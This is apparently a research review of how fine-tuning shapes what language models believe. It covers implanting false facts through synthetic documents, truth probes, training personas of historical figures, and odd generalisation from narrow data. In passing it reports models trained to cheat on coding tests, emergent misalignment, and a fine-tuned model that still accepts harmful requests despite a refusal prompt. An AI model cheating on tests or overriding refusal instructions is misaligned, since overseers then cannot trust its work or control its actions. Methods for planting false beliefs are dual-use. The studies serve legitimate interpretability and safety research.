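| Ordinary truth | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary falsehood | No | No |
| Implanted truth | Yes | Yes |
| Implanted falsehood | No | Yes |

A standard probe is trained on the first two rows, where the columns agree, so it could be tracking either column. The columns differ for implanted falsehoods, which makes it possible to test which one the probe tracks. The test also needs implanted truths, because without them a probe could succeed by labeling as false everything it associates with synthetic documents.

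Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 topics without any implants. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probe could therefore succeed only by using a difference between truth and falsehood that held across topics.

The probe classified most implanted falsehoods as false, except for all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the probe's training data, it classified more of the events before the cutoff as false, which suggests that SDF also changes the model's activations in a way unrelated to truth.

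The result for events after the cutoff is less surprising than it sounds, because the model had no earlier knowledge that could reveal the falsehood. The list of false events includes a real one, the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers. The three earlier events are better evidence that SDF can make a false claim look like ordinary knowledge, since the model had some information against them.

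### Is a detectable belief still genuine?

If a probe can still detect a false claim that a model uses and defends, the model may have kept some record that the claim is false. The claims with the most contrary evidence in pre-training were the easiest to detect, which fits this explanation. The probe direction also overlapped with features that respond to conspiracy theories, false statements and hypothetical scenarios.

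But some of the features the probe used concerned how normal or surprising something was. The synthetic documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, perhaps because the model that wrote them treated the claims as strange. A probe could detect these signs of surprise without detecting disbelief, just as a person can remember that a fact surprised them and still believe it.

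Even if these models do record that an implanted claim is false, the record matters only if they use it, as Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard requires. Nobody has shown that the adversarial direction affects these models' answers. Researchers could suppress the direction and see whether the model defends 450°F more firmly, or strengthen it and see whether the model returns to 350°F. They would need to run the same tests on ordinary facts, since pushing activations towards "false" could make a model deny anything.

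On current evidence, SDF can implant beliefs in plausible false events that pass all three kinds of test. The cake claim is weaker. A model can use it in code and estimates and defend it through long reasoning, but claims like it often fail when the model has to criticise them, and adversarial probes can distinguish them from true claims. "Partial belief" describes such a claim better than "genuine" or "fake".

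### How far one false fact spreads

A belief should also affect related beliefs. One can measure this by applying truth probes to the implanted claim, to statements that it makes more likely, and to unrelated controls, before and after SDF. For example, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025, but the discovery shouldn't affect whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The table gives the average change in the probe's probability that a statement is true, for two small Llama 3 models.

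| Implanted fact | 3B: claim | 3B: consequences | 8B: claim | 8B: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, beliefs about each claim's consequences always moved in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. In the larger 8B model, unrelated beliefs stayed mostly stable, but only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to its consequences. The cake claim's score rose from 0.09 to 0.47 in that model, while scores for related statements barely changed. Llama 3.3 70B did use the cake claim when estimating bakery costs, so spread may depend on model size, or on whether a test uses bare statements or written answers. Each group had only 20 statements, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

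Implanting false facts also narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for ordinary true and false statements. In the 8B model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe did not restore it. Training on neutral or truthful dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so a smaller gap isn't a reliable sign that a model has learned something false.

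### Stated preferences and factual documents

Learning a fact may also change what a model says about other facts without changing what it does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares training on conversations with training on synthetic documents. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views shifted answers most on direct political questions and less on more distant ones, but it also changed behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers on the same subjects, but not on loosely related ones, and didn't affect behaviour on the separate tasks.

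Models trained on documents did act on what they had learned in the smart oven case, where the code needed a temperature and the implanted fact supplied that part of the answer. By contrast, a fact about factory farming doesn't determine what to do unless the model also has a relevant preference. Conversations in which the assistant expresses political views train that kind of preference directly.

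The two kinds of training also differ in subject and format. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats could implant facts as effectively as synthetic documents could when the model trained on both sides of the conversation. A fairer comparison would put the same facts and the same preferences into both formats. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence that first-person training can change behaviour than that preferences inherently spread further than facts.

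### Reactions to a late bus

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used first-person training that never stated the belief. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self shape how people react, what they notice and how they explain events. For example, someone who feels incapable might blame their own planning when a bus is late.

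The researchers had GPT-4o write brief reactions to everyday events that reflected one of six beliefs (worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable and capable), with roughly 340 reactions for each belief. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each belief, with a prompt that described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor.

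They then gave ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each of its 96 items describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The analysis covered only items unlike the training examples, such as those about what someone remembers about an event or why it happened.

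Wu and colleagues distinguished three possible results. If the models had learned only wording, their choices on new kinds of questions should change in no particular direction. If they had learned a gloomy or cheerful register, all three beliefs that match that register should become more common. If they had learned the belief behind the reactions, that belief should increase the most.

The trained belief's share of choices rose from 16.7% (chance level) to between 31% and 41%. Among replies with the same emotional tone, its share was 46% to 52%, compared with the 33% expected if training had changed only the tone. The exception was training on the "unlovable" belief, which increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations didn't produce these shifts.

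The changes also carried over to roles outside the counselling scene. Between 44% and 88% of the shift remained when the models had no system prompt or one that called the model a helpful assistant.

The models' behaviour changed most clearly when factual questions included "I don't know" as an option. Models trained on "incapable" reactions chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than those trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. Even on questions that both got right, the "incapable" models were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when it was offered. On another set of factual questions, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs for Llama and Gemma, although negative beliefs lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points. The training had mostly changed whether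 the models gave an answer, as warmth training seems to do when a user suggests a wrong answer.

### Do beliefs about oneself meet the same standard?

Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. By the standards that Slocum and colleagues apply to facts about the world, the evidence is strongest on generality, because the effect extended to new kinds of question, other roles and a task that never mentioned the belief. The evidence is weaker on the other two parts of belief depth. Wu and colleagues didn't test long conversations or responses to contrary evidence. They found activation directions that shifted an untrained model's choices towards a belief when added to its activations, but the largest shifts were only 30% to 60% as large as those produced by training. They didn't compare "I am incapable" with statements the model represents as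 true.

It is also unclear whether the beliefs were about the model itself. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about other people, the answers shifted by similar amounts, even for a person who never appeared in training. The replies also became more likely regardless of the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer clearly favoured the trained belief. These results are consistent with the model becoming more inclined to talk like someone with low self-esteem, whatever the subject. Putting a persona description in the prompt reproduced most of the changes in behaviour, which also fits a change of character.

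Character and belief are harder to separate in a model's claims about itself than in its claims about baking cakes. The correct oven temperature is the same whoever is speaking, so researchers can have the model answer questions about it in another voice. But the "I" in "I am incapable" refers to the speaker, so telling the model to become someone else changes whom the sentence describes. The sentence may be true of a character the model is playing and false of the model's own abilities.

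Researchers can check a model's beliefs about its competence against its performance. They could ask it to predict how many of 100 questions it will answer correctly, compare the prediction with its score, and then show it the result. An "incapable" model that predicted 40, scored 70 and predicted 40 again for a similar test would be keeping a false belief about itself despite the evidence. If it raised its prediction to 70 but still sounded discouraged, the training would have left it with a style of speaking that the evidence didn't change. "Unlovable" has no comparable score, so a test of that belief would have to examine whether the model's expectations of other people stay consistent across roles and change when those people treat it well.

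## Training a model to play historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues used claims about the outside world, such as the one about the aether, to test whether playing a character changes what a model treats as true. They chose historical figures because it is hard to say what an invented character should believe, but historians know which theories educated people accepted in 1882 and which discoveries came later.

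### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted or rejected

The researchers sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the figure would have endorsed them. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

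The main comparison is between false claims that people believed in Darwin's era and other false claims. If playing Darwin only made the model more tolerant of false statements, both kinds should score higher on a truth probe. If it moved the model towards Darwin's views, only the claims believed in his era should score higher.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 figures, including Thucydides, Marie Curie, Richard Nixon and a generic Victorian spiritualist. The two kinds of falsehood cover the same topics, but the era-believed claims are mostly theories that serious people once defended, while the era-false claims include invented events and errors that people had already exposed. A model's training data probably includes many texts that defend the aether and none that describe the invented events.

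### Four ways to create a character

The first and simplest method was a system prompt giving the figure's name, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. The second put up to 32 biographical facts in the context, as questions and answers that never named the figure. It comes from *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, in which Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as the target figure after about six facts. The third was ordinary fine-tuning, with a LoRA adapter for each figure. Claude Sonnet 4 played each figure in turn and answered the same 300 questions, including whether people can truly change and which smell brings back memories.

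The fourth method was Open Character Training (OCT). Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed it to give assistants a lasting personality, such as sarcastic or loving. It has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the student favour the teacher's answers over its own.
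3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its new character, such as a biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all of them.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the teacher's in-character answer, y⁻ is the student's usual answer, π and π₀ give their probabilities under the model in training and the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the in-character answer becomes more probable or the usual answer becomes less probable. Ordinary fine-tuning directly rewards only the first change.

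Maiya and colleagues tested whether their models stayed in character when told to drop any role-play. Characters made with OCT were generally more robust than those made with system prompts. OCT's third stage helped when the trained model had to continue a conversation whose first answer came from the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised a classifier's score for recognising the character from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. These tests measured a character's manner, so they don't show whether the model also accepts the character's factual beliefs.

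### The calibrated scale

Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, because fine-tuning can shift or stretch the whole scale. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore convert a raw score s to

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

where F is the average score of known falsehoods and T the average score of known truths. An average falsehood gets 0 and an average truth gets 1. Calibrated lift is z after training minus z before.

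Suppose, with invented numbers, F is −3 and T is 1 in the original model, and the aether claim scores −2. Then z = (−2 + 3)/4 = 0.25. After training, F is −2.5, T is 2.5 and the aether claim scores −1, so z = (−1 + 2.5)/5 = 0.30. The raw score rose by one point, but the calibrated lift is only 0.05 because most of the rise came from a change in the scale.

The researchers also compute a "protection gap", the change for era-believed claims minus the change for era-false ones. This gap can be positive even if no claim looks more true after fine-tuning. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary persona fine-tuning lowered the raw scores of era-false claims by 1.67 points, era-true claims by 1.00, and era-believed claims by only 0.07. The Darwin model's score for the aether claim changed little while its scores for other statements fell.

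### A convincing Darwin who drops his claims

After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B, a judge model found that 98.4% of answers embodied the historical figure. The rate was 100% with a system prompt but only 50.4% with 32 biographical facts. With those facts, the rate ranged from 80% to 100% for famous figures and was 0% for some obscure ones.

To test the model's commitment to a claim, the researchers let it assert the claim and then replied that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the claim was true. Another model judged whether the answers defended the claim in the first test and were consistent with it in the second.

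| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary fine-tuning | OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated lift | +0.05 | +0.124 |
| Era-believed claims defended | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Era-believed claims reasoned from | 34.5% | 70.1% |
| Era-false claims defended | 0.5% | 13.5% |

The lift for OCT is a protection gap, measured at layer 30 with a probe refitted to each trained model. OCT's higher defence rate for era-false claims suggests that it made the models somewhat more likely to defend false claims in general. But the difference in defence rate between the two kinds of falsehood also grew, from about 14 percentage points to 49, so most of the increase in defence was specific to what the figure would have believed.

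OCT had a weaker effect on Qwen3-8B. The OCT-trained models defended 42% of era-believed claims, compared with 17.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and their protection gap was +0.089, compared with +0.047.

More data doesn't seem to explain the difference between the methods. The researchers trained Ada Lovelace models on 4,000 and 7,049 in-character examples, using ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama version with more data still defended only 3.3% of its era-believed claims and reasoned from 25.8% of them, although its calibrated lift reached +0.17 at layer 56. This control covers only one figure, but it shows that a probe score can rise without the model becoming more willing to defend the claim.

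### Why the model retracts in character

When challenged about the aether, the model fine-tuned to play Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and said that the question was beyond his competence. The model withdrew its claim about the aether but kept Darwin's voice, modesty and biography, so the character and the claim must be at least partly separable in the model.

One explanation is that the training taught the model how Darwin speaks without changing what it treats as true about light. The model would then start by asserting that the aether exists because that is the most probable opening for a Victorian naturalist. Once the user mentions that experts disagree, the model's own information also counts against the claim, and the model can correct the error in character by admitting ignorance.

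Darwin's character could also explain the retraction. The prompt used to generate his training answers described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and a real naturalist might well have deferred to physicists. But modesty alone should make the models retract true claims as well. Across the 15 figures, they defended 64.9% of era-true claims and 14.2% of era-believed ones. This difference fits the first explanation better, because the character accepts both kinds of claim while the model's modern knowledge supports only the era-true ones. Comparing claims in each figure's own field with general claims would show how much of the retraction was deference to specialists.

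A model can also learn a false claim as something that only one character believes, and give the false answer as that character while keeping the correct information for others. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on about 20,000 documents that said Qwen3 held some false belief, for example about the role of lipoic acid in an enzyme, and that identified the belief as false. For most harmless errors, the model then made the false claim more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. The effect was strongest when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. The model made the claim much less often when the error could harm the user.

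### Why deeper training also lowered modern truths

Someone with Darwin's views should accept the aether and reject continental drift. OCT significantly lowered the probe scores of modern truths relative to truths the figure already knew, but prompts, biographical facts and ordinary fine-tuning did not. At layer 56 of Llama, scores for modern truths fell by 0.146 more than scores for the already known truths after OCT, compared with 0.039 more after ordinary fine-tuning, both on the calibrated scale. The OCT models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, although an actor playing Darwin would deny them too.

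Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning draws on a representation of Darwin the model already has, so its modern knowledge can stay unchanged. OCT's training objective offers a more specific explanation. In its second stage, the rejected answers come from a model speaking as a modern assistant, and DPO makes those answers less probable, including any modern science they contain. In the third stage, the model writes about its own character, beliefs and values, producing texts that resemble the synthetic documents Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. Training models to play historical figures with each stage alone would show which stage matters.

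Whether OCT damages a model's factual knowledge seems to depend on whether the character's description calls for false answers. Maiya and colleagues' "loving" Llama scored 45.4% on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the original model's 45.9%. Their "misaligned" character, whose constitution called for misleading advice, scored 34.1%. This pattern fits the results for historical figures.

The evidence on modern truths has two weaknesses. First, the era-disbelieved statements weren't matched by topic to the era-true ones, so a difference in topic could explain part of the gap. Second, the drop appeared on Llama only with a refitted probe, and on Qwen it was small, at about 0.04 with either the frozen or the refitted probe.

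### How much depends on the probe

The choice of probe also affects the comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and OCT. The table gives the protection gap at layer 56 of Llama.

| Probe | Ordinary fine-tuning | OCT |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, in raw points | +0.93 | +0.56 |
| Refitted, on the calibrated scale | −0.029 | +0.201 |

Ordinary fine-tuning itself added little to the gap measured with a frozen probe. Its effect seems larger than OCT's because the fine-tuned models also had the figure's system prompt, which alone produced a gap of +0.86. OCT also rotated the truth direction much further from its original position, so a frozen probe may miss part of the change. Keeping the original direction but recalculating F and T for each OCT model gave a gap of +0.39, which was positive for all 15 figures. This is good evidence that OCT moved era-believed claims along the original truth direction,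 and that the frozen probe understated the change because its scale was out of date.

The results also depend on which layer is probed. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), the data repository for an earlier anonymous version of the study, lists a gap of +2.56 raw points for biographical facts at layer 20 of Qwen, while the later version reports +1.18 at layer 24. On Llama, the plain-text probe ranked ordinary statements in chat format no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so the researchers preferred layer 56. The OCT lift of +0.124 comes from layer 30, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the contrast with ordinary fine-tuning also appears at layer 56 with refitted probes.

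Probe scores were only weakly linked to the models' behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the layer-30 scores of 1,800 statements believed in the figures' eras with whether the fine-tuned model defended each one. The correlation within each figure averaged 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. The models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The correlation is too weak to predict what a model will do with a single claim. The real link may be stronger, because the probe was unreliable in chat format at that layer and because a rare yes-or-no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score.

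The correlation may arise because some claims are easier to believe and to defend. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using the change in each score from training, and the correlation fell only to 0.15. Differences in plausibility that existed before training therefore explain at most part of the correlation.

### Truth, plausibility and endorsement

A probe fitted on plain facts may respond to how plausible or widely accepted a statement is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* warns that truth probes probably capture a mixture of fact and common human belief, because models learn from what people write. If so, a statement that the aether exists could score higher in a Victorian context because Victorians accepted it, even if the model still treats it as false.

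Before any persona training, the probe gave era-believed claims (discarded theories) an average score of −1.10 and era-false claims (invented events and old errors) −0.97. If the probe measured general plausibility, the discarded theories should have scored higher. General plausibility is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still respond to what is plausible in the current context.

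*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that context often changes a probe's output even when the context shouldn't affect whether the statement is true. The historical experiment has the same problem. At layer 30 of Llama, a figure's own biographical facts produced a protection gap of +0.88, facts about the other figures produced +0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced +0.33, so much of the effect didn't depend on the facts being about the right figure. On Qwen, only the figure's own facts produced a positive gap.

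The researchers also checked whether the truth probe was measuring what the figure would endorse. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. The cosine similarity between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This rules out the simplest objection, that the model represents "true" and "Darwin would say so" along the same direction.

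Probes at right angles can still give matching scores. For example, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) always give equal scores if every activation is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), because the properties they measure occur together in the data. Removing the endorsement direction from the activations and measuring again is more informative. After this removal, OCT's protection gap kept 61% of its size on Llama and 78% on Qwen, so endorsement, as this probe measures it, explains only part of the shift. Removing one direction can't rule out other features that occur together with endorsement.

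### Whose turn the statement is in

Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn when they measured the probe scores, so the model read it as something the user had said. This avoids confusing truth with the answer the model is about to give, but it could hide a change that appears only when the model speaks as the character.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found large changes when they measured activations in the model's own turn. They replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B, then asked yes-or-no questions and read the activations at the answer. They had trained their factuality probe partly on prompts that told the model to give the opposite of the right answer, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by tracking the expected reply. After a conversation in which the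 model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Its scores for basic science stayed about the same.

In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, since a change of belief would not reverse with every speaker. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect on the scores, perhaps because it was clearly fiction.

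These results weaken the claim that role-play leaves a model's truth representation almost unchanged, because the model fine-tuned to play Darwin might also represent the aether as real while speaking. Slocum and colleagues found that a standard probe classifies prompted false facts as true, which supports this possibility because they also read activations at the model's answer. But their prompts included arguments for the false fact, whereas the Darwin prompt only described a man and his era, so the position of the statement may not be the whole explanation.

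The OCT result is more convincing because the shift appears in the user's turn, where it is harder to explain as readiness to give an in-character answer. To distinguish role-play from a broader change, researchers could score the aether claim in the user's turn, in Darwin's answer, and in a modern assistant's answer after an instruction to drop the role. A high score only in Darwin's answer would indicate role-play. If the score stayed high in all three places and the OCT model had really dropped the role, the training would have changed more than the character.

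## Old bird names and nineteenth-century answers

Sturgeon and colleagues told their models which person to play, or trained them on long answers in that person's voice. A much weaker cue can have a similar effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, such as "cardinal grosbeak", a name for the northern cardinal in nineteenth-century books. The model could then answer questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues cite an example in which it claimed that the United States has 38 states.

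That number was correct from 1876 to 1889. The training data contained no dates, so a change in vocabulary had changed what the model said about the country. The model must have learned the number in pre-training.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes another example, in which a model learned only to match numbers with German city names, such as 91 with "Danzig". Its outputs then included unprompted German nationalism and Nazi-era history.

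Researchers describe the bird result in two ways, sometimes in the same paper. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) says in its abstract that old bird names can induce a nineteenth-century persona, and in its introduction that the training induces "beliefs that a model is in the 19th century". The answer "38 states" is consistent with both claims, although they are different.

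### Selecting a likely speaker

Marks and colleagues explain the effect with their persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about which of the characters learned in pre-training the assistant is. Someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely than most people to live in the nineteenth century, so training on those names makes nineteenth-century characters more probable.

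For two candidate speakers, the update is

posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ

where n is the number of examples and L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable each example answer is from the first speaker than from the second. Suppose a Victorian speaker would use an old bird name half the time and a modern one 5% of the time, so that L = 10. Suppose also that the odds start at 1 to 999, and that the Victorian would answer "38 states" with probability 0.9 and the modern speaker with probability 0.001. All these numbers are invented.

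| Examples | Odds, Victorian to modern | Chance of a Victorian speaker | Chance of "38 states" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 999 | 99% | 89% |

After three examples the odds are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1. The model has not relearned any facts, because each speaker's own probability of answering "38 states" is the same in every row.

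On this account, the training does change one thing that resembles a belief. Marks and colleagues write that it raises the model's credence that the assistant character is in the nineteenth century. A novelist can likewise set a story in 1880 without forgetting what year it is.

The calculation leaves out other speakers who would use the old names, such as a modern museum curator with a fondness for them. The curator and the Victorian are equally likely to use these names, so training on them leaves the odds between the two where pre-training put them. The trained model will mostly answer "38" if the Victorian starts out ten times as probable as the curator, and "50" if the curator starts out ten times as probable as the Victorian. A modest difference in what two models learned in pre-training could therefore determine whether the effect appears.

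In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer an account based on how close test prompts are to the training prompts, rather than on characters. They measured this distance in the original model's activations. Across 12 settings in which narrow training had made a model malicious, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If the same holds for models trained on old bird names, questions about natural history should get more Victorian answers than questions about software. A persona could also produce that pattern if prompts close to the training data evoke it more strongly, so the correlation doesn't rule out persona selection.

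### Where the effect fails

*Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle*, a replication from April 2026, found the effect only for some models and datasets. The effect vanished when the researchers added simple prompts during training.

The persona selection model predicts this when prompts give a reason for using the old names, as it does when they explicitly request insecure code. If every question asks for the nineteenth-century name, a modern assistant is as likely as a Victorian to give it, so L is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999.

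Evidence from prompting alone is harder to fit. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* showed that about six biographical facts in the prompt can lead a model to answer as a historical figure. The facts were about Hitler, and each was harmless in itself. The share of answers identifying with Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve as the researchers added facts, as expected if each fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If the odds had started at 1 to 999, reaching even odds after six facts would take a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 per fact. Llama's average score for good values on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, although the facts covered things like favourite music.

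But the same method produced essentially no shift with bird names, even with up to 90 examples in the prompt. On the simple calculation, 90 examples should be overwhelming. The researchers suggest that a prompt can bring out a persona only if it is coherent and common in the pre-training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on bird names does bring out a nineteenth-century speaker in some models. Perhaps a model that sees 90 old bird names in one prompt treats them as a quiz with its own rules, which would explain the names without a nineteenth-century speaker. The researchers observed models inferring from the prompt that the user wanted them to adopt a character, and they call the prompted shifts largely role-play. They also mention early experiments in which fine-tuning produced deeper personas.

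More training also makes a fine-tuned persona harder to override. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and then filled the prompt with ordinary AI answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form". These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes over the training data, but only 14% after five.

### Thousands of datasets with side effects

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen examples of such surprises, most built by hand. Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, including answering as if in the nineteenth century, and looked for training data that would produce each one but still look like ordinary instruction data.

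One of their four methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and generates about 150 examples from each. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples, then score its answers, how natural the data looks, and how well other models can guess the data's effect. The best descriptions go into the next round with small edits.

The search found 6,575 datasets that still increased the target behaviour when a stronger model judged the answers. The researchers then trained five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on each dataset. Of the datasets that produce the nineteenth-century persona, 85% did so in all five models, compared with 72% of datasets across all behaviours and 55% of those for approving of drunk driving.

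These results measure something different from the April replication, which they seem to contradict. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that had already worked on one model, and they counted an effect as carrying over to a new model if it was significantly above that model's base rate, however small. They describe many of the effects as modest, and some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. The most surprising datasets also carried over least often. Only 53% of those whose effect no automated auditor had guessed worked in all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effect all the auditors had guessed.

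Human readers rarely predict the effects. When 21 machine-learning researchers guessed which of the eight behaviours the search had targeted, they were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time on the same datasets.

The collection shows that hidden cues to a speaker's period are easy to find, and that different models often respond to them in the same direction. It provides less evidence about belief, because a judge gave each answer a single score for how clearly it fitted a description of someone living in the nineteenth century, and both archaic prose and an outdated fact could raise that score.

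### Why some changes stay in their training context

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies when a trained habit spreads beyond the prompt it was trained with. It proposes that a model has a default persona, which appears without special instructions and also influences the personas that particular prompts bring out. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes what the personas share, so the habit spreads, while training under a distant prompt changes something more local.

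They taught two models four habits (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests), each under 15 different system prompts. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one they computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 60 points. Each prompt's persona was located before training by averaging the model's activations over 10,000 web passages that followed the prompt, and its distance was measured from the average without a system prompt. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

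An intervention supports the causal claim. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it does by default, which shrank the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught it flattery under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For goblins, narrowness fell less, from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

Training on bird names without a system prompt affects the default persona, and on this account, changes to that persona should spread. The account also helps explain how a simple prompt could contain the effect, though it doesn't imply that every prompt would. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, presumably because that prompt barely differs from the default. All four habits concern conduct or manner, so it is unclear whether an apparent fact, such as the number of states, would spread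 or be contained in the same way.

They also trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted every one. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A bird-name model tested with an instruction to answer as a modern assistant could likewise still give some Victorian answers, even if fine-tuning had not changed its beliefs.

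### Models trained only on old text

A model fine-tuned on old bird names can answer as if it were a Victorian, but its pre-training also covered later events. A few recent models never had that later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of them, Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

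Researchers can measure this ignorance without questioning the model, by computing its surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model, in bits per byte) on short descriptions of historical events. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events and found that Talkie's surprisal rose after its cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events on models trained only on old text, including their own TypewriterLM. Surprisal in those models rose for events after their cutoffs, while in a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed comparatively flat.

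The separation from modern knowledge isn't perfect. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, because the filters missed some modern text. Its developers also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during post-training, which left an earlier version writing in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

Still, prompting can't create the same condition in a modern model. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling such a model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. The problem is worst when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. For example, a modern model playing an investor in early 1929 might avoid mentioning the crash but still recommend selling.

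### What imitation gets right and what it exaggerates

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of model on 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and the reference answers nearly always come from the texts. Models are scored on the probability they assign to authentic answers compared with wrong or anachronistic ones, and on the quality of the answers they write.

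Talkie did best on probability. Its base version preferred the authentic answer on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, while the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B did so on 10.8%, partly because a modern model finds modern wording more probable whatever it says. In free writing the order reversed:

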